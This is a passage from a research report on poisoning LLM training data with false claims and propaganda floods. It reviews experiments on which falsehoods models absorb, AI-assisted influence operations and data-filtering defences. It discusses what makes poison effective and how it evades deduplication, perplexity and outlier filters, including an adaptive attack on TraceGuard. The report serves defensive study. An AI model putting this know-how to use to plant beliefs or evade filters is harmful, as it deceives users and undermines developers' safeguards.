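The comparison changes if the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. The 40,000 pages contain 20 million tokens, 38 times as much poison as Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on at the lowest rate. But Graf and colleagues' poison all favoured one company, whereas Pravda's articles cover many subjects. If one article in 40 promoted the same claim, those 1,000 pages would contain 500,000 tokens, about as much as shifted that base model by 11 points. Accurate text on the subject could still weaken their effect, and post-training could remove it.

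A source's share of the pages on one topic can also be much larger than its share of the whole corpus. Suppose 400 of the Pravda pages describe a minor incident and only 100 other pages in the corpus mention it. Pravda would then supply 80 percent of the pages on that incident, although its share of the whole corpus would still be 0.0002 percent. On a subject with a million accurate pages, the same 400 pages would make up only 0.04 percent.

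Small languages have the same problem. Suppose a multilingual corpus of 10 trillion tokens includes 1 billion in one small language. In that language, 10,000 Pravda pages of 500 tokens each would make up 0.5 percent of the text, five times the highest rate tested by Graf and colleagues. They warn that such languages may be easier for attackers to saturate, though they trained their models only on English. A model might carry over accurate information from other languages, but none of these experiments tested whether that would protect it.

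## Which false claims a model takes up

Poison Fountain puts different errors in every document, whereas a propaganda network repeats the same stories. Experiments suggest that, when two floods are the same size, a model is more likely to take up the repeated stories.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions for a given type of problem contained the same mistake, produced by a single false rule.

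Half of the solutions were correct, so a model that merely reproduced frequencies would give the correct one half of the probability. To see whether a model does better than that, Krestnikov compared the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

A model shows no preference for the truth if it gives 50 percent of the probability to the correct answer and 50 percent to the wrong answers combined. Most earlier studies compared the correct answer with just one wrong answer, which exaggerates the model's preference for the truth. For example, if ten wrong answers get 5 percent each, the correct answer wins every one-to-one comparison.

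When the training errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution over the wrong one from its training data in 87.4 percent of pairs. The correct solution's share of the total was only 59.0 percent, a real but modest preference that smaller models trained on the same data did not show. When the errors followed a single false rule, models of every size showed no preference. The correct solution's share ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 percent, and was closer to 50 when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

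Krestnikov later repeated the test with larger models and added a third kind of error, in which a digit in the problem determined which of several wrong answers appeared in the data, so a model could learn the pattern. The table shows the correct answer's share.

| Errors in the training data | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
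| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Several answers, learnable pattern | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |

The low share in the last row may only mean that the models were less sure of the arithmetic. It does not show that they preferred the falsehood. A similar model still favored the correct answer over the specific wrong answer that fit the pattern, giving the correct answer 65 percent of the two answers' combined probability.

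The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and one correct rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. On this account, the longer a false system's description is, the more strongly models should resist it. Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the correct answer's win rate in pairs from 47 to 79 percent, but only because the wrong answers were split between the two rules. The correct answer's share of the total stayed at 48 percent. In the other, false rules that required a model to store more numbers also failed to raise that share. Resistance seems to depend instead on whether the model can predict the error, although one consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution,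 left the correct answer with 55.6 percent.

Scattered errors therefore have two disadvantages for an attacker. The model slightly prefers the truth to them, and they split the remaining probability among many wrong answers. Even when Krestnikov included four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one kept 36 percent of the probability instead of the 20 percent its frequency would predict. A consistent falsehood has neither disadvantage. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. That rose to 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent of the solutions followed the rule.

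This suggests that Poison Fountain's approach is a poor way to teach a model anything false, and that a propaganda network's repetition is a better one. However, the evidence comes from tiny models doing school mathematics. Krestnikov did find the same lack of preference in Wikipedia text after replacing names consistently (every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo"), but a flooder can't rewrite the whole corpus. A false story about a war has to compete with accurate reports of the same events and with everything else the corpus contains about the countries involved.

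### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model might also give a false claim less weight because of where it appears. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about each alias, such as what the person did, and on statements linking an alias to a person. Each statement had one of two meaningless tags, which served as artificial sources. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.

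The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, using both tags but no questions. Nothing in this text showed which statements to rely on. The model still answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed how much it learned from later text. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

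If pretraining works the same way, sites like Pravda's would have less influence, because many other pages contradict their claims, but a false sentence on a reliable site would be more effective. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time instead of always, the model took up false statements with that tag more than true statements with the unreliable tag, even though questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. An attacker who gets one false claim into Wikipedia might benefit from the accuracy of the rest of the site.

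However, "reliable" in this experiment only meant that a source agreed with other training text. A flooder could imitate that by publishing many pages that support one another, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories might come to be treated as reliable in this way. An unknown source may not be at much of a disadvantage either. In one test, the model took up statements more when their tag was new to it than when they had the reliable tag, a result the researchers could not explain.

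Later work has not settled whether this happens in real pretraining. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a similar 2023 result by Berglund and colleagues, and suggests that models infer a source's reliability because it explains the rest of their data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li improved memorisation of biographical text by putting a special marker in front of it. They took this as a sign that the marker helped models recognise good sources, but their experiment also used only two synthetic sources.

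The best evidence that models don't favor trusted sources comes from a study that used more realistic documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a Llama model on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented a false fact as true. Some versions had well-known people and institutions vouch for the claim, some had invented ones, and some had none. The model adopted the claim equally firmly in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, so style may matter more than names.

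All of these documents agreed, so the model had no conflicting claims to choose between based on their sources. A real flood would create such conflicts, and a source's reputation might then matter more. Krestnikov cites earlier work by Li and colleagues in which models trained on conflicting information favoured the more formal text.

Finished models do associate names with credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when passages in a prompt contradict each other, models prefer the one from the source with the better reputation. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that when models that process both images and text rate news brands, their ratings correlate with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. But in *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model fully kept an untrustworthy source from influencing its summaries, even when instructed to ignore it.

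These three studies concern retrieval, where the prompt often names the source. Pretraining text usually doesn't include the page's address, so a model would have to recognise a source from its style, its subjects or a name in the text. Developers could add source labels, a possible defence covered in a later section. Without labels, it is risky to assume that a model will discount a flood of false claims because they come from disreputable sites.

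### How much of the text on a topic has to be false

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studied continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model on newer text. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 simple facts, each paired with a plausible falsehood, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal. The text presented these claims in styles such as news stories, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and the researchers varied what share of it was false.

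| False share of the training text | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55 percent for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, which does not match these results. In all conditions, roughly a quarter to a third of answers chose neither the true nor the false option. More false text therefore mostly turned right answers into wrong ones, without noticeably increasing the share that chose neither.

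The training text covered only the 52 facts, so these figures are the false share of the text on a topic, not of a whole corpus. A flooder could reach such shares on a minor incident that few documents mention, but would be unlikely to on a widely covered topic such as the speed of cheetahs.

A model would keep its preference for a long stretch of training and then switch quickly. When all the text was false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 of 12,000 training steps. A developer who tests a model partway through an update might therefore see no sign of a change that is about to happen. The models also gave fewer correct answers when the researchers asked the questions in Russian, although they settled on the planted answer less often than in English.

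*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) supports the link between a claim's frequency and its uptake. In all nine runs of its continued-training experiment, models shifted towards whichever of two competing associations appeared more often. The average effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model, so the same share of false text may affect one developer's model much more than another's.

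Both experiments probably overstate what a flood would do during an ordinary update, because they concentrated training on a few claims. In *Layer of Truth*, the models' scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, and their explanations eventually broke down into repetition. A real update would include far more unrelated text, which might prevent some of these effects.

### How deeply a model adopts a false fact

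A model can repeat a false claim when asked about it directly but not use it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested what they call belief depth by checking whether a planted fact affects related tasks, whether it withstands challenges, and whether the model represents it internally the same way as facts from its original training.

For each of 24 false facts, researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models trained on it usually applied the false temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models also kept to most of the false facts when told that their training had included something false, and through a four-turn debate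 with another model. Letting a reasoning model think for longer before answering made almost no difference.

The exceptions were mostly claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One model used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Invented recent events were easier to plant. Events dated after the model's original training data ended contradicted nothing in that data, and earlier ones contradicted some of it but not basic knowledge. The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most tests.

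Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found similar signs inside smaller models, using a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. Before the models were trained on documents supporting a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when they dealt with it. After training, these words largely disappeared for that fact but still appeared for other false ones, so the models had not simply lost the ability to distinguish true from false.

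Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to adopt a claim after only 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The documents worked best when they stated the claim clearly and did not contradict one another, while looking realistic mattered much less. Paraphrases of a single text were about as good as varied documents at changing models' answers to direct questions, but much worse at changing their behavior on related tasks.

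The experiment is better evidence of what kind of text works than of how much of it a flooder would need, because a flooder would face harder conditions. These documents had no accurate pages on the same subject to compete with. The models had also already been through post-training, so no later stage could weaken the effect as instruction tuning did for Graf and colleagues' brand preferences.

### When answers and decisions differ

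In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured how much a false answer learned in training affects a model's decisions. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained matching models on true statements. They then tested the models with a guessing game.

The game uses eight cards with city names. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four of the cards, and a rule picks the card that best fits the answers. The rule is fixed, so any difference in the picks comes from the model's answers. The table shows how often the models chose the false capital when asked directly, and how their results in the game differed from those of models trained on true statements.

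| Model | False answer when asked directly | False capital picked in game | Correct picks in game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | +14.4 points | −22.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | +4.0 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | +3.1 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | +4.4 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | +1.7 | −7.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | +10.3 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | +2.4 | −3.3 |
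| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | +3.8 | −5.3 |

Part of the gap comes from the design of the game, because the rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. A model has to favour the false capital in several answers before the pick changes. The direct test also closely resembled the training statements. But the gap appears even in single answers. On questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side only 42 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for models trained on true statements.

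These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models did apply false facts in other tasks. The difference is probably due to the training text. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates, which are closer to the paraphrases that produced shallow effects in the earlier study. Many near-identical sentences might therefore change what a model recites more than what it does, while varied articles could change both. Nobody has compared the two kinds of text in the same game.

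Training on false claims can also change a model's choices in a game even when it still answers the direct question correctly. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its pick changed from the true capital to the false one.

Further training on true statements corrected the models' direct answers but not always their decisions in games. When false statements had replaced true ones in the original training, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. But they picked it in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never learned the falsehood reached 88.4 percent after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones,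 as they would if someone flooded the web with them, the corrected models did much better, picking the true capital in 82.7 percent of games.

### The story can outlast the number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Actually, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained separate copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, and unrelated text. They then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

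The models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Most of these answers were to questions that did not mention arson. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183, and others said that police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people. Searching the answers for "183" would therefore have missed more than half of the false ones.

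A second experiment found that models learned the false number and the false arrest claim separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" led models to repeat the arrest claim in 58 percent of answers. When passages gave the false number but described the charges accurately, models repeated the number in 42 percent of answers and never made the arrest claim.

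False text made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens, a far higher share than a flood could reach in a whole corpus. The results also varied between the three training runs, with the arson claim appearing in 2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers. The main comparison is still convincing because the models trained on unrelated text almost never made the claim. The models also kept the part that every post agreed on, as in the mathematical experiments.

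### Side effects of training against existing knowledge

Even when a model does not fully adopt a false claim, training on it can make the model's answers on unrelated subjects harmful or dishonest. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to harmless questions, then asked it about unrelated subjects. As the wrong answers in mathematics became more extreme, the share of these misaligned responses rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent.

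The effect was strongest when a model gave the false answer but its internal activity still favoured the true one. For 11 of 12 false claims about news events, training answers that described a coherent world in which the claim was true caused less misalignment than answers that only asserted it. False training data that tells a believable story may therefore be harder to notice, because the model adopts the story more fully and behaves more normally afterwards. The experiments used only questions and answers for training, so it is unknown whether false web pages in pretraining have the same side effects.

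## What more capable models add to the attacker's side

Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest that thousands of varied documents, all clearly stating the same false claim, are the text most likely to change a model. A language model wrote those documents, so writing them is no longer the hard part. An attacker must also get the documents past duplicate removal, keep them consistent, find websites that will publish them, and guess what a developer's filters will keep.

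Most evidence about how real influence operators use AI comes from the companies whose models they use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that relied on Claude. The operators wanted to influence people rather than a model's training data, but they faced several of the same problems as someone flooding training data. Such company reports cover only the customers a company caught, and miss anyone who runs an open model on their own computers.

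### Fluent text in many languages

One account, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency called LKM Company, wrote and rewrote articles for about 70 invented news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In Bangladesh, a single operator used a program that had Claude write 15 headlines and three full stories per run. Over about 100 runs, it produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories.

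Cheap fluent text is therefore an observed trend, but cost may never have limited flooders. The Pravda network's software, which only copies and translates, publishes about as many articles in an average day as the LKM sites did in total. Copying also remains popular. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose Russian promoters used ChatGPT for social media posts. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

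Better models mainly improve the quality of the attacker's text, especially in languages the operator doesn't speak. One article on the Burke Institute's site called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because translation software had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated. A current model would be unlikely to make that mistake. The improvement could matter most in small languages, which are easier to saturate, but nobody has tested this by training a model.

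Even stronger models would probably not improve the writing much. Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, in any of the nine operations. Price or timing may be the reason, but the cheaper models evidently wrote well enough.

### Repetition and consistency

Programs that remove near-copies generally look for short runs of words that documents have in common. A thorough rewrite shares few of these with its source, so the programs should treat it as a new document. Operators already rewrite a great deal. The LKM network turned the same news story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences. An election-manipulation platform in Malaysia used Claude to reword real news reports several times before publishing them under invented names.

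These networks do rewrite articles, but the effect on duplicate removal is conjecture, because nobody has run their articles through a curation pipeline. Operators who use a model to save effort also don't necessarily vary their articles much. On 11 September 2025, the LKM sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which helped Anthropic recognise them as one network. A pipeline like Olmo 3's would probably have kept only one version in each language.

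Attackers benefit from keeping their documents consistent because models resist scattered errors better than a single repeated falsehood. Some operations already use AI tools for this. One that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates gave Claude the same file of aims and instructions in hundreds of sessions. Another, aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, used a shared AI agent with memory files that listed banned words and approved sources. People with separate accounts could produce matching material without talking to each other.

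These files kept slogans and loyalties constant, which is easier than keeping the details of an invented event consistent across thousands of articles. Slocum and colleagues' generated documents show that a model can do the harder task in a laboratory. *IO Factory* (2026), which presents a system for simulating influence campaigns, cites research in which AI agents kept stable personas and worked towards shared goals. An operator might be able to sustain this for months on real websites, but that is still conjecture.

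A commercial operator may not want its articles to be consistent. LKM's sites changed sides depending on who was paying, and a model trained on articles arguing both sides has no single claim to learn. The network published 318 articles about its main subject, the Democratic Republic of Congo, whereas Slocum and colleagues' models typically needed 2,000 or more documents to learn a single claim.

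### The labour of placing text

Publishing on one's own websites is easy. LKM registered its domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites together. Getting text onto websites that other people run and readers trust is much harder.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) is the company's own report on a Russian and an Iranian operation whose accounts it had banned. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russians ran a fake research organisation and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. These employees apparently didn't know who they were working for, and they produced much of the organisation's published research themselves. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for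 influence campaigns* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles to real editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. That is about one article per invented journalist per month, which a human freelancer could easily manage without AI. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches, but editors still had to accept them. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

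The Russian operation used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of its false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material confined to one community on one platform, to 6. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

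| Operation | Main use of the model | Where the material appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political campaign | Batches of 50 tweets | One social network | 1 |
| LKM Company | Original and rewritten news articles | Its own sites and X accounts | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Headlines and stories for videos | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Social media and Telegram | Low 3 |
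| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff management | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
| Russian front in Latin America | Internal reports and forged documents | Front organisation and news outlets | 5 |

The amount of text explains little of this pattern. LKM's thousands of articles stayed within its own network, while the radio scripts reached a real audience because a station the Wagner Group founded in 2017 broadcast them every day. According to NPR, OpenAI also found that stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters in 2024 that AI increased the volume of propaganda but did not solve the problem of distribution, according to LAist.

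These ratings measure human audiences, but crawlers also collect pages that hardly anyone reads, as they did with Pravda's. Poor reach is therefore only weak evidence that a campaign will stay out of training data.

Reaching many human readers can still help or hurt an attempt to change what a model learns. A popular false story gets copied more often and onto better websites, as with the RT article about biological weapons that Llama had memorised. But it also draws rebuttals. The fact-checks and denials that followed the Russian forgeries are now on the web, and a later corpus may contain more of them than of the original claims. An attacker who only wants to change models might therefore do better with a story that no journalist notices.

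AI can do part of the work of placing false information online, and automated account management is an observed trend. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. The Malaysian platform controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The Burke Institute's promoters used ChatGPT to write replies to real users' posts on Substack, a newsletter platform. These replies resemble the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied.

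More capable models might let an attacker post undetected on thousands of independent websites, but this is conjecture. Based on Graf and colleagues' figures, several thousand comments might plant a backdoor, and a capable agent could plausibly write and post that many. But moderators and spam filters would catch some of them, and website owners can use better models too.

### Guessing what the filters keep

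An attacker's knowledge of filters depends more on access than on intelligence. Anyone can run the public pipelines, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues needed no advanced model to work out which layout rules determined whether a nonsense page was kept. In Graf and colleagues' tests, having a model reword planted comments did not clearly help them survive.

Two experiments from late 2026 show what is possible with more access. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a Claude model could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made another model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of some poisoned data.

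Both results come from experiments on small models in which the researchers controlled the training data directly. Someone flooding the web can't test text against a closed lab's screen, choose the clean documents that accompany it, or even make sure that it gets into the training data.

Practising on a public pipeline is a poor substitute for practising on the target's own if the two differ. C4 and DCLM treated Poison Fountain's text very differently, so text tuned to pass one could fail the other completely, and a commercial lab's filters may not resemble either.

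### Limits that better models leave in place

Someone who floods the training data of a closed model gets almost no feedback, whereas a marketer who tries to manipulate search results can check the ranking every day. The attacker cannot see which pages the crawler collected, which ones the filters removed, or how often the rest appeared in training.

Questioning the finished model gives an attacker only limited evidence of whether the flood worked. Detecting a shift of two percentage points in answers that are otherwise split evenly takes roughly 10,000 independent answers each from the old model and the new one. A program can collect those cheaply, but the two models also differ in size, in post-training and in the rest of their data, so the attacker could not be sure that the flood had caused even a clear change. If the flood failed, the attacker could not tell whether the text had been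 filtered out or had been used in training without effect.

The delay before a model's release is a further obstacle. Even the newest web pages in Olmo 3's corpus were almost a year old when the model was released. An attacker who had to wait for each new model before changing tactics would get about one attempt a year. Anthropic notes that several of the operators it banned had timed their campaigns to national elections. Flooding training data would be nearly useless to them because the vote would be over before the model came out, whereas a chatbot with web search can pick up a false story within a day.

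Planted text also competes with more and more ordinary machine-written text, such as product descriptions, summaries and automated local news. This helps the attacker because fluent machine prose on an unknown website no longer looks unusual. But accurate automated pages could also fill some of the gaps in coverage where false claims do best. For example, a site that summarises a village council's minutes every week leaves less room for an invented story about the village. Developers might also become more selective about new pages from unfamiliar sites, which would make all such pages, including the attacker's, less likely to enter the training data. Nobody has measured the net effect.

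### Faster retraining and open pipelines

The limits on feedback and timing come from how developers work today, so they could weaken even if models stopped improving. If a developer updated a model every month with text from the latest crawl, an attacker could see the results of twelve attempts a year instead of one. Each update would also contain less text than a full corpus, so recent false pages could make up a larger share of it.

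At its peak rate of 23,000 articles a day, the Pravda network would publish about 690,000 in a month. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contained about 700 million addresses that were new to it. If the crawler collected every Pravda article and the pipeline removed none, the network would supply about 0.1 percent of the new pages, which is close to the highest poison rate Graf and colleagues tested. The real share would be far lower, because the crawler would miss articles and curation would remove others. Developers can also mix older text into each update, and frequent updates would let them correct a mistake sooner.

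Open pipelines weaken the other limit, the attacker's lack of feedback. If a developer publishes its filters, an attacker can test text against them before posting it. If the developer also publishes the corpus, the attacker can search it afterwards for the planted pages, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched FineWeb for Nepenthes. If the model is open too, the attacker can test directly what it learned. For a fully open family such as Olmo, the attacker therefore already has most of the feedback that a closed lab withholds, although only after each release.

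How much this would help against closed models depends on how similar their pipelines are, which outsiders do not know. An attacker could also test an attack by training a small model on planted text, but the results might not carry over to a large model, which may lose more of a planted preference during instruction tuning.

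## Detecting false documents by their content and statistics

Ordinary quality filters test a document's form, so removing false text requires other methods. Most of these look for a side effect of poisoning, such as copied wording, improbable word sequences or an unusually strong effect on the trained model, and few check whether claims are true. Methods that rely on a side effect miss attacks that work without producing it.

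### Copied text

Duplicate removal compares the short runs of words in each document. If two documents contain the sets of runs A and B, their similarity is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Scores range from 0 for texts with no run in common to 1 for identical texts. Ten billion documents form too many pairs to compare, so the program computes a short numerical signature for each document and compares only documents whose signatures partly match.

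Removing duplicates works well against floods of copies, and large pipelines already do it, so it adds no work for a defender. The homemade tarpit that Zhang and colleagues studied served one page under 13 addresses, so removing duplicates deletes most of its output. But it removes almost nothing from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate new text, and it would probably miss most of a flood that a language model had reworded.

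Deleting copies also destroys evidence, because a hundred near-identical articles on supposedly independent sites suggest coordination. A developer who counted the copies before deleting them would know which sites to investigate.

### Improbable text

Perplexity filters remove documents that a small language model predicts badly. For a document of L tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

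A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens.

Long stretches of gibberish sharply raise a document's perplexity. If ordinary text has a perplexity of 30 and random tokens have one of 100,000, a document that is half gibberish scores √(30 × 100,000), or about 1,700. Souly and colleagues' backdoor documents, which ended in several hundred random tokens, would therefore be easy to catch. With the same figures, a gibberish comment of 50 tokens on a page of 1,000 would raise the page's score only to about 45, close to the median of 42 that Zhang and colleagues measured for FineWeb. Scoring each passage separately would expose the comment with little extra computation.

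Small oddities are harder to find. One published attack adds a rare word to short film reviews. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter reduced the share of surviving reviews by only 3.4 percentage points.

Removing unpredictable text is nearly useless against fluent falsehoods, since Poison Fountain's text was more predictable than ordinary web text. A developer could instead remove suspiciously predictable text, but that would also remove plain, accurate writing and much of the legitimate machine-written text on the web.

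### Unusual documents

Outlier detectors learn what normal documents look like and flag those that differ most. Many use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. A document whose list is far from all the others is an outlier.

Text anomaly detectors can miss most of the poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset. In a September 2026 experiment, described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. They ran three detectors on the questions, the answers, and both together, and set each to flag 2 percent of the data. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found none of the poisoned examples. The best one, run only on the answers, found 38.8 percent of them, and 36.9 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

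Furukawa and Oprea also had a language model judge the quality and safety of each example. It flagged 4.1 percent of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Flagging examples at random would have done about as well, because 1.9 percent of the data was poisoned.

The poison in this experiment consisted of ordinary-looking mathematics exchanges that contained nothing false but made the finished model more likely to reveal other people's training examples. The result is therefore better evidence about inconspicuous poison in general than about false claims. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly concludes that most older defences fail when poisoned examples look statistically normal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that language-model judges and word-frequency checks stopped standard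 attacks, but that no data filter they tested reliably removed a subtler kind of poison.

False news articles would probably be hard for outlier detectors to catch too. Embeddings mostly capture subject and style, so a false report about a war has an embedding close to those of true reports about the same war. In a flood, thousands of articles also make the same claim, so each has many close neighbours. A developer could search for such dense groups instead, but a genuine news agency story that hundreds of papers have rewritten would form one as well.

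### Patterns that poisoned examples share

A few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *TraceGuard* that such examples must therefore have something in common, even when each looks normal by itself. They built a filter for datasets that pair images with text, where a typical attack teaches a model to connect a picture with the wrong description.

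For each example, TraceGuard finds the ten with the most similar images and checks whether their texts are similar too. It then finds those with the most similar texts and checks whether their images are similar. It also measures how often the example's phrases recur in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase would make the text fit better with those of similar images. It uses six such measures to build five rankings and counts how many place the example in the top 10 percent. Examples with high counts form a suspicious group, which the filter can adjust by looking for uncommon phrases that its members share. The filter also sets how much to remove, since a defender wouldn't know how much of the data is poisoned.

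Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean data. The next-best filter removed 46.9 percent of the poison and 23.0 percent of the clean data. In 13 configurations, models trained on the data TraceGuard kept scored at most 1 percent on the measure of attack success.

Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always stop the attack. In one configuration, TraceGuard removed 91.3 percent of them, but the attack's success rate was 93.1 percent before filtering and 94.0 percent after.

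Li and colleagues report several other limits:

- When they varied the amount of poison in one attack, the filter missed it at all four rates they tested below 5 percent.
- An attacker who knew how the filter worked cut the share of poison it caught to 12.7 percent in one attack, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6 to 16.5 percent. In another attack, the share caught fell to 1 percent, but the changes also made the attack itself much weaker.
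- The filter removed 5 to 10 percent of datasets that contained no poison and came from one source, and 20 percent of a mixed one.

The first limit matters most for web text, because a rate of 5 percent is 5,000 times the 0.001 percent at which Graf and colleagues could still shift a base model's preferences. Most of TraceGuard's measures also compare images with text, so it would need a redesign for ordinary web pages. The reasoning behind it applies to web pages too, because a flood that teaches one false claim has to repeat that claim. But a developer would need a way to tell the false claim from true news that many sites repeat.

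### Influence on the trained model

Influence scores estimate how much each training example changed the finished model. The usual formula is

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

Here ∇L(train) describes how error on the training example changes with the model's parameters, and ∇L(test) does the same for a trusted test example. H describes the curvature of the training error, as in Halder and colleagues' theory. If the score is far from zero, giving the training example more weight would noticeably change the model's error on the test example.

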